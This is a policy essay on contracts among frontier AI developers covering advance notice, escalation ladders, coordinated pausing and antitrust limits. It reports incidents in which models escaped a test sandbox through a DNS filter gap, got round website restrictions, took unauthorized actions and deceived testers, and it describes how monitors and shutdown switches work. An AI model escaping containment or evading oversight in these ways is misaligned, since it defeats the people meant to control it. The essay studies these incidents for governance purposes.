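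If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its advantage over the runner-up, *d*. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without being overtaken. With an advantage of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an advantage of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

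If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level equal to the lower of *μ*/(*ne*) and 1. This is safer on average than full knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

But real developers already know roughly how good their own models are. For a duty of notice, the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Solving the model for two teams with enmity of 0.5 gives these average chances of disaster:

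| Range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Telling teams about each other's capabilities doubles the risk when those capabilities vary widely, because a strong team that would otherwise have felt secure may learn that its rival is close behind. It lowers the risk slightly when the teams have similar capabilities. A leader that knows the size of its advantage can take just enough risk to keep it, while one that is guessing may take more.

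In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that what rivals know about each other can raise or lower the risk, depending on the conditions of the race.

The Armstrong model describes a single race with one winner. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and the lead changes. They can also respond later to a rival that cut corners, which no team in the model can do. The model is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, but it does show that a notice is most dangerous when it reveals that two developers are almost level.

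### Ways to make notice safer

A contract could limit the notice to the fact that one member expects to cross a threshold in the next six months, leaving out the developer's name, the date and the score. This would be enough for the other members to check their safeguards, but there are so few frontier developers that they could probably guess which one it was.

A better option is to send the notice to a neutral holder, such as an auditor, who keeps the details secret and tells rivals only what they need in order to act. The contract would have to specify in advance what the holder may pass on. If the holder sent members a message only when nobody was close to a threshold, members would soon realise that no message meant somebody was. A short bulletin in the same form every quarter would reveal less.

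Along with the notice, the contract could require every developer to meet the same safeguards before crossing the same threshold. In the Armstrong model, if no team may choose a safety level below 0.8, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 can choose 0.9 and still win, because the runner-up can't lower its safety enough to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 10%, even though both teams know exactly how close they are. What rivals learn from a notice is less dangerous if they can't respond by cutting safety.

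Stelling and colleagues recommend a similar rule within a single company, under which a measured level of risk triggers a required level of protection. Most companies leave themselves more freedom, saying that they "may consider" pausing development. Some also measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip at all of them together. A matching duty between rivals would be verifiable only if the contract listed the safeguards as procedures, such as keeping a monitoring system running or completing an outside security test.

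### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much stronger matching duty in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
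5. Work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and public pressure is the only penalty for not pausing. In the second, developers sign an agreement that commits them to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells the other developers when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

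The shared auditor suits a duty of notice best. An auditor who tests every developer's models on a timetable doesn't rely on developers to report their own findings, and can warn the others without revealing much about the model. Under the voluntary version and the simple agreement, the first developer to find a danger has to stop first, which gives every developer a reason not to look very hard for dangers.

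A pause also helps some companies more than others. If the leader's model fails a test and everyone stops related work, a rival a year behind loses less than the leader and may catch up in areas the pause doesn't cover. The scheme can't work without the leader, which has the most to lose from joining.

Felstead lists a pause of this kind among the ways developers could cooperate, because it would give them time to investigate and keep the race from escalating. It is also the item on the list most likely to worry competition authorities, since rivals would be agreeing to produce less. Notice alone doesn't carry the same risk, so a contract should separate the duty to give notice from any duty to pause. The duty to give notice could then survive if a court struck down the pause.

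### Precedents in European AI law and American merger law

Article 52 of the EU AI Act already requires developers that sell models in Europe to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must give notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier.

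The second starting point makes this a duty to give advance notice. The Act's preamble explains that developers allocate computing power before they train a model, so they can know before training ends that it will pass the threshold. In effect, the law relies on a plan, which leaves documents behind, and developers don't have to predict what the model will be able to do.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model is not dangerous, but it still has to send the notice. If it doesn't, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

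The European duty has two gaps that a contract could fill. The notice goes to the Commission, which publishes a list of the models concerned but must protect trade secrets, so rivals may learn little. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research could fall outside it.

American merger law has a longer record of requiring advance notice. Before 1976, the authorities often learned of a merger after it had happened, when it was hard to undo. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor in 1957, and the government took 17 years to separate the two companies. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 now requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing most deals worth more than about $130 million. They must then usually wait 30 days, or longer if either agency asks for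 more information.

The problem with late notice is much the same for AI. Separating two merged companies is difficult, and so is recalling a model that anyone can download or repairing the damage a model has done inside a company. Several details of the merger rules would also suit an AI contract:

- Companies can file before they have a final agreement if they swear that they honestly intend to complete the deal. A developer could likewise swear that it intends to start a training run.
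- Clearance lasts for one year, after which the companies must file again. A notice about a model could lapse too, so that developers couldn't file one vague notice and rely on it forever.
- The law keeps filings confidential, apart from their use in legal proceedings.
- Companies that complete a deal too early can face fines of more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because one buyer had taken control of parts of the target's business during the waiting period.

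The merger rules are a good precedent for notice tied to an event, because merging companies choose when to complete a deal, just as developers choose when to start a training run or let staff use a model. Developers don't choose the day a model's score will reach 180, so the rules are a poor precedent for notice tied to a forecast. The government can also go to court to block a merger, while the recipient of an AI notice might have no such power.

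### How the duty scores on the three tests

If an event triggers the duty to give notice, an arbitrator can verify compliance by comparing the date of the notice with computing records, access logs and the fingerprint of the model's files. If the trigger is a forecast, the arbitrator can check only whether the developer applied the agreed formula. The most practical contract would require one notice before a large training run and another at least ten days before first internal use. It would also use test scores as a backup trigger for models that become more capable without a large run.

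The competitive disadvantage depends mostly on who receives the notice. Rivals who received a detailed notice would learn how far ahead the developer was, which could reduce safety as well as the developer's lead. If a neutral holder kept the details, the main drawbacks would be the risk of a leak and the wait before internal use. A leak could be expensive for a company preparing to go public, so few people should have access to the notices.

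Confidential advance notice to a public authority has strong precedent. Neither the European nor the American rules require a company to warn its competitors, which is another reason for AI developers to send their notices to a neutral holder.

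## A duty to follow an agreed escalation procedure

A rival that receives an incident report, or an auditor that holds a notice about a new model, needs to know what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. It adds that companies with rehearsed escalation procedures and established contacts respond better than those that improvise. In the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues, incident-response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

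An escalation procedure gives people at the lowest level a fixed time to settle a problem. If they don't, it goes up to more senior people, who can do more about it.

### A specimen ladder

In this draft, the members jointly appoint a chair who works for none of them. The procedure starts when a developer's monitoring system raises an alert of the most serious kind, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A member can also start it by sending the chair written evidence of a danger at another member. Every deadline runs from when the procedure starts.

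| Rung | Deadline | What members must do | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contacts | 4 hours | The developer tells the chair and a named contact at every other member, and each contact acknowledges the message | Alert log, message times |
| 2. Engineers | 24 hours | Technical staff from all members confer, and each member states in writing whether it has checked for the same fault | Attendance list, chair's minutes, written answers |
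| 3. Executives | 3 days | Executives with the power to halt a training run meet, and the developer answers in writing whether it will stop the activity, for how long and why | Minutes, signed answers |
| 4. Outside body | 7 days | The chair informs an agreed public authority, and the developer decides whether to pause more widely and records its reasons | Authority's receipt, signed decision |

A problem moves to the next level unless everyone at the current level agrees in writing to close it, much as under the Pharmacopeia contract. This way, nobody can keep a problem at a low level by refusing to decide.

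Four hours is enough for the first message because the developer only has to report what the model did, whether it is still running, and what the others should check. The developer doesn't need to know the cause to send it. The full incident report has its own, later deadline.

The procedure is weakest at its first step, because a developer whose monitoring never raises a serious alert never has to call anyone. Auditors would therefore have to check the monitoring as well as the calls.

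### Why a duty to meet is enforceable and a duty to stop usually isn't

Everything in the table is a duty to contact, meet, answer or record. The developer has to consider a pause, but it may decide against one.

Suppose the contract instead required a developer to stop training "if the danger is serious". A model gets out of its test environment and sends a dozen harmless questions to a website. The developer's expert blames a faulty filter that took an afternoon to fix. A rival's expert replies that the model searched for a way out and may do something worse next time. Months later, an arbitrator has to judge how dangerous the model was.

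Real decisions to stop can be even harder to fit into a rule. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there was no single decisive event. Researchers had repeatedly seen models misbehave, to different degrees, while abilities grew faster than expected, a combination that no contract could have listed in advance.

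A narrower duty to stop can be enforceable if stopping is the default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule of this kind. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If a contract imposed the same rule, an arbitrator would need only the times of the alert, the stop, and any signed finding that the alarm was false to check compliance.

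This works for a single training run over a few hours but is a poor fit for a company's whole research programme, because somebody must eventually judge when it is safe to start again.

A company can also hold every required meeting and still make a terrible decision. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because cold could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' objections.

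Morton Thiokol and NASA had conferred, answered and signed, so they would have satisfied most of the specimen ladder. The contract should therefore also require that any engineer's written dissent go up to the next rung unedited. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a step in that direction: OpenAI employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. A contract could let them take it to the chair too.

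### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September OpenAI was training an unreleased model on a task that involved searching the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the model should have seen only an offline copy of web content. But the model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

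TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier. The rule appears to cover unauthorised internet access. If it does, staff let the run continue for about two hours too long. An outsider can calculate this overrun from three timestamps in a log, without judging how dangerous the model was.

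OpenAI then made a second, larger decision to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It made both decisions itself, and no outside body seems to have had a say. It's unclear when the larger pause began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt on Friday 25 September. A contract would have to define whether a pause starts when the first run stops or when the last one does.

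OpenAI told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but nobody else can verify a company's confidence. The incident report that IANS quotes contains more concrete conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then carry out further red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems. An arbitrator could at least check that the red-teaming took place.

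OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during its August pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A contract could require the developer to lodge such a document with the chair before restarting. The chair would confirm that it answered a list of agreed questions but would not judge whether the answers were right. This would partly address people's online complaints after the pause that outsiders had no evidence of the promised safety work. Some suspected that "we paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

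There is no public sign that OpenAI warned rival developers before it announced the pause. Under the specimen ladder, those developers' contacts would have heard on 20 September, and their engineers would have conferred by the next day. Other developers probably rely on similar filters, which they could quickly check for this kind of gap. TechSpot reports that, in another case, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, and that even the affected authorities did not learn of it until September.

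OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it itself fails. This addresses the failure of 20 September fairly directly. It would also help an arbitrator, since a log would record to the second when someone gave the order and when the model stopped.

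But the 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to stop the job. OpenAI seems to have taken up to five days to make the larger decision in September, and a faster switch would not have shortened that time.

### Anthropic's dropped promise

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause.

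Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

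Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while rivals were racing ahead, which is when such a promise matters most.

The critics are right that the new policy is weaker, but the old promise would have been hard to enforce. It depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards, and Anthropic could change it by publishing a new version. Outsiders can check the new commitments more easily, because they can see whether a report was published by its due date.

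A contract could address Anthropic's main reason by making each developer's pause conditional on the others pausing too, as in the coordinated pausing scheme. Executives would need to meet to agree on such a pause, and the third rung provides that meeting. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though the companies might find it hard to agree.

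Anthropic has also paused some training without being required to. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. So a developer may well stop when its own model has plainly misbehaved, but this case is weaker evidence about what it would do if only its rivals could see the danger.

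### False alarms, hostile alarms and haste

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers working through a huge backlog of incidents in September. If companies called each other about every suspicious event, their contacts would soon stop answering.

The rungs reduce this problem by filtering out false alarms. Suppose the members' monitoring produces 20,000 serious alerts a year, and 20 of them are real emergencies. Staff pass on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. The contacts then receive about 219 calls, of which only 19 (9%) are real. If the engineers then close 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, the executives meet about 28 times, and 18 of those meetings (64%) concern a real emergency. The filtering also stops two of the 20 real emergencies from reaching the executives.

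A false alarm that leads only to a call is also cheap. A two-hour call with twenty engineers, at $500 an hour each, would cost $20,000. A pause of 11 days would cost far more, $110 million at the invented figure of $10 million a day used earlier for a delayed model. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company that is behind can afford this less easily. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion.

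With sums that large at stake, a rival might be tempted to raise an alarm just to slow a competitor down. If a false alarm had a 10% chance of causing an 11-day pause, it would cost the target $11 million on average. Under the specimen ladder, the same alarm can only force the target to attend meetings and answer questions, so the rival would have much less to gain. It might still use the questions to find out about an unreleased model. When one member raises an alarm about another, the answers should therefore go to the chair, who would filter them as a neutral holder filters notices.

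A deposit could discourage the remaining hostile alarms. A member that raised an alarm about a rival might deposit $1 million and lose it if the chair found that the alarm had no reasonable basis. If the chair wrongly condemned 5% of honest alarms, an honest member would lose an average of $50,000 per alarm. Members could probably bear that, but a $100 million deposit would raise the average loss to $5 million and silence honest members too. Members should never have to pay a deposit to raise an alarm about their own models.

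The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a short deadline requires them to explain an incident's cause before they have found it. The first rung of the procedure avoids this by leaving causes to the full incident report.

OpenAI has set longer deadlines for telling the public. Fried and Sabin report that it will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, and will allow more time for complex cases involving third parties. It met the six-day limit for the escape of 20 September. But OpenAI decides which deadline applies to each case, and six business days is too long to wait if a rival's filter has the same gap.

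### Drills and the chair

Real emergencies should be rare, so most of the evidence about whether the ladder works would have to come from drills. The chair could call each contact once a month at an unannounced hour and record how long they took to answer. If a company's contact fails to answer 10% of the time, the chair has an 81% chance of missing the problem with two calls a year, but only a 28% chance with twelve.

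Twice a year, the chair could also order each developer to halt a harmless test job and time how long the halt takes. Such a drill might have exposed OpenAI's faulty automatic shutdown before 20 September. If a drill failed, the contract could require the developer to repair the fault within a fixed time. It could penalise only developers that skipped the drill or left the fault unrepaired, because companies would press for easy drills if failing one brought a penalty.

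The chair should be able to call a meeting, ask questions and write the minutes, but not order a stop. A chair with that power could cost a company $110 million by mistake, and few developers would sign. The members would also need a deputy for each time zone and a rule that escalation continues if a member's executive doesn't attend. The minutes would record the absence, which would itself be proof of a breach.

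### Terrorist videos, chip flaws and hotlines

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. After the attack, the forum created its Content Incident Protocol for similar emergencies.

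The protocol applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed a real murder or attempted murder and the footage is spreading on members' services or seems certain to. The forum alerts its members, contacts governments and keeps communication open until it declares the incident over. Members share digital fingerprints of the footage to help each other find copies, but each company decides under its own rules what to remove.

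By the end of 2022 the forum had activated the protocol four times, starting with an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019. After the shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, members shared fingerprints of hundreds of videos and images, but a copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, still drew more than three million views. The protocol shows that competitors can run an emergency procedure for years when it requires them to communicate but leaves the final decision to each company. Their task was easier than AI developers' would be, because anyone can see a video and a company loses little by removing it.

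Software and chip makers have more experience of working together to keep commercially sensitive emergencies secret. When a privately reported flaw affects several companies' products, the companies often agree on an embargo, under which nobody publishes details of the flaw before a set date. They then release their fixes at the same time, so that the first company to act doesn't show attackers how to break into the others' products.

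The largest test involved Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in processors. Google's researchers reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Those companies and their customers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, worked on repairs for seven months and planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but press reports forced them to do so six days early. Many smaller cloud companies and the US government's cyber emergency team had heard nothing until then. The companies cooperated closely, but none had to stop selling affected processors. Intel kept selling them throughout the embargo and launched a new generation in October 2017.

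Some embargoes have firm rules. The private mailing list for makers of Linux systems, for example, allows at most 14 days of secrecy. Penalties tend to be mild and to change how a party takes part in the procedure. In 2017 the OpenBSD project repaired a Wi-Fi flaw before the embargo ended. The researcher who found the flaw had reluctantly agreed, but announced that they would notify OpenBSD of future flaws closer to the publication date. An AI developer could be penalised with a similar partial loss of access.

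An embargo works best when a flaw can be fixed and everyone can install the fix by a certain date. If a model has learned to look for ways out of its test environment, its developer may have no fix to release.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Condon reports that they agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

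Neither government appears to have published rules on what would trigger a message or who would have to answer it, and the channel is too new to have a track record. Experience with military hotlines suggests that a duty to answer matters. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. A contract between companies could at least penalise a member that refused to answer.

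### How much of the ladder a contract can enforce

The duties to call, meet, answer and record reasons are about as verifiable as any in this field, and developers can test them in drills before an emergency. A duty to stop is verifiable only if stopping is the default for a particular job, an alert starts the time limit, and a named person must sign to keep the job running. Developers should leave wider pauses to executives' judgement and enforce only the duty to consider them.

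Meeting and answering puts a developer at only a small competitive disadvantage, as long as the chair controls what rivals learn. The default stop is a bigger disadvantage, because every false alarm that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes interrupts a training run. OpenAI already accepts these interruptions internally, and its rivals might accept them too if all of them were bound.

Competitors have shared warnings and kept to common timetables for years when dealing with terrorist videos and chip flaws, but neither arrangement obliged them to halt work on a product. Both arrangements are also largely voluntary, so developers that made the escalation procedure binding would go further than either group has.

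## What competition law allows rivals to agree

A contract requiring developers to halt work would also be an agreement between competitors, and some agreements between competitors are crimes in the United States. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit became public in September, soon after the heads of three of the companies called for a slowdown. The allegations are unproven, but the suit shows that it can take little to prompt an accusation of illegal coordination.

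### What the law forbids outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply two standards. As Felstead explains, they normally treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, good motives are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does.

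Developers could break the stricter rule while trying to improve safety. Two might set a minimum price for their safest models so that neither has to cut its safety budget. They might agree that one will sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. Several might agree to delay their next models, the case Felstead examines most closely.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a restriction on output, if the product couldn't exist without cooperation. The Supreme Court did so for college football in 1984, because teams have to agree on rules before they can play, though it still struck down the restriction. Developers would struggle to use this argument for a joint pause, since each already sells AI models without such an agreement.

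Safety may not count as a benefit either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One antitrust expert, answering anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), thinks the decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

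Felstead expects most safety cooperation to survive the rule of reason. That seems right, but under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, developers might not be able to defend joint testing by arguing that it made a catastrophe less likely. They could still argue that it gave customers more reliable models, because companies compete on quality.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring civil cases, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. Suppose companies unlawfully agreed to a pause that kept a better model from 30 million subscribers for two months, and a court valued the loss at $2 per subscriber per month. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million,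 and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that pauses on its own is safe. Several developers that happen to pause at the same time are probably safe too. But an agreement does not have to be signed, and a plaintiff can try to prove one from meetings and messages. The FTC has also pursued companies for inviting a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a competitor how the two could end a price war. A chief executive who publicly offers to stop training if rivals do the same takes a similar risk. Asking Congress for permission is safer because the law protects petitions to the government.

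In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that a company can stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The promise to assist could therefore turn a lawful decision into an unlawful agreement.

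### When exchanging information is unlawful

Competition can suffer even if rivals exchange information without agreeing on anything. Suppose two developers could each release a new model in March, and each plans to because it fears the other will. If one learns that its rival can't be ready before June, it can also wait until June and keep selling its old model at the old price. Customers then wait three months longer for a new model.

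In 1969 the US Supreme Court found that eighteen makers of cardboard boxes had violated competition law by telling each other, on request, what they had last charged a particular customer. Together they shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States. Each remained free to set its own prices, but the court found that the exchange tended to keep prices steady because the industry had few large sellers.

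Courts now judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. Sharing future plans is riskier than sharing past events, and sharing one company's figures is riskier than sharing averages. The risk is also higher when there are few companies, as there are in frontier AI development.

Under a 1996 policy for health care, American agencies would normally not challenge an exchange of price and cost data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. Six frontier developers could meet the five-provider minimum, but the leader might well exceed 25%. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from old or combined data.

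Having a neutral third party hold the data is not a complete defence either. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected figures from competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports without company names. The department alleged that the reports helped the processors raise prices and limit supply.

### Exposure of the four duties

| Duty | Exposure | Source of the risk | Drafting that lowers it |
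|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Low | Reports may stray into product plans or lead members to drop a supplier together | A fixed form for technical facts; use for protection only; each member chooses its own suppliers |
| Joint testing | Some | Tests of unreleased models reveal abilities and timing | An auditor tests unreleased models; rivals get results after a delay; each developer decides alone on release |
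| Advance notice | Considerable | The notice reveals what a developer will soon have, and when | A neutral holder keeps names, dates and scores; members get a combined bulletin |
| Escalation | Low for calls and answers, high for a joint pause | A promise to stop together looks like an agreement to restrict output | Separate written answers to the chair; each developer decides alone whether to pause |

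**Incident reports** mostly concern past events and technical faults, which reveal little to a rival about prices or launches. They carry a less obvious risk, because the notices described earlier name any outside supplier involved. Several developers used the same security firm, Irregular, for the tests that went wrong in 2026. If those developers had agreed to stop using it, Irregular could have accused them of a boycott. The notice should therefore give the facts about a supplier without a recommendation, and members should not discuss whether to keep using the supplier.

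**Joint testing** carries little risk when the model is already on sale, because a rival can buy access anyway. Testing an unreleased model is riskier because, as Felstead notes, a competitor with access may be able to infer sensitive information about the market, even if nobody discloses a launch date. The contract should avoid a shared pass mark that a model must reach before release, since members would then be agreeing to keep some products off the market. Giving each developer the right to release its model when the testing period ends reduces that risk.

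**Advance notice** is harder to draft because the usual precautions make it less useful. Delaying a notice to rivals by three months would be legally safer, but the model might already be in use by then. The neutral holder proposed earlier avoids this delay because it can receive the full notice immediately and tell rivals only which safeguards to check.

**A joint pause** carries the most antitrust risk. Of the versions of coordinated pausing described earlier, Felstead finds that voluntary pauses raise little concern, while a signed agreement to pause risks *per se* condemnation. Using a shared auditor with objective tests would give developers an argument for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, which resembles an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

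When executives meet at the third rung of the escalation procedure, a court could find an agreement if one says "I'd stop for two weeks if you would" and another nods. Each developer should instead send its answer to the chair before hearing anyone else's, and the chair should pass on only what others need to protect their systems. A lawyer should attend and stop any discussion of how long each company might pause. These rules would make the matching pause that Anthropic wants harder to arrange, because no developer could make its pause conditional on another's.

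A default stop is easier to defend because each developer halts only its own run after its own alarm, usually for hours, but it is still a term in a contract between rivals. Developers could argue that it is a minor restriction needed to make a lawful safety programme work. Courts generally judge such restrictions under the rule of reason.

Penalizing a member can also expose a group to antitrust liability. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal *per se*, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. An AI safety group might not get the same treatment if large customers bought only from its members. It should give an accused member written reasons and a neutral hearing before expelling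 it.

### Legal shelters and their status

| Shelter | Protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | In force until 11 December |
| Joint agency statement on cybersecurity, 2014 | The agencies consider properly designed sharing unlikely to raise concerns | Apparently still in place; does not bind courts |
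| Competitor-collaboration guidelines, 2000 | "Safety zones" for low-risk cooperation | Withdrawn in December 2024; no replacement seems to have appeared |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single damages after a filing | In force; excludes most limits on selling products |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue | Available on request |
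| Draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act | Exemption for sharing information and assistance on frontier model risks | A May 2025 proposal, not law |

The 2015 Act is the strongest of these for incident reports but also the least dependable. Felstead quotes its exemption, which covers private companies that exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would probably cover a report on how an agent got through a network filter, but probably not a report that a model had deceived its testers.

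A law of 3 February 2026 renewed CISA 2015 retroactively from its original expiry in September 2025 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The Act had expired again four days before the renewal (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

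*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended through 2035. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

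If the Act lapses, sharing does not become illegal, but companies lose their statutory defence. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned during the 2025 lapse that the added risk fell particularly on sharing between private companies. A multi-year contract therefore needs a fallback. During a lapse, for example, reports could go to the auditor, who would check that they contained only technical facts before forwarding them.

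The 2000 guidelines protected research cooperation if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two developers testing each other's models might have qualified, since Google, Meta and others would have remained independent. A contract among all the leading American developers probably wouldn't have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were updating the guidelines.

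The research Act dates from 1984, when it had a slightly different name, but it is still useful. Felstead thinks it would probably cover jointly designed attacks on models and the exchange of technical benchmarks. Companies that notify the government of their venture are liable only for single damages if they lose an antitrust suit over it. The Act also protects bodies that write technical standards, but not the competitors who sit on their committees. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI therefore could not rely on it to protect its members.

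A business review letter would suit the first three duties well. Developers would send the Justice Department their draft contract, and the department would reply that it intends to sue, that it does not, or that it declines to say. The letter would state only the department's present intention, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Reviews can be quick. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and that July the Justice Department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and other drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments.

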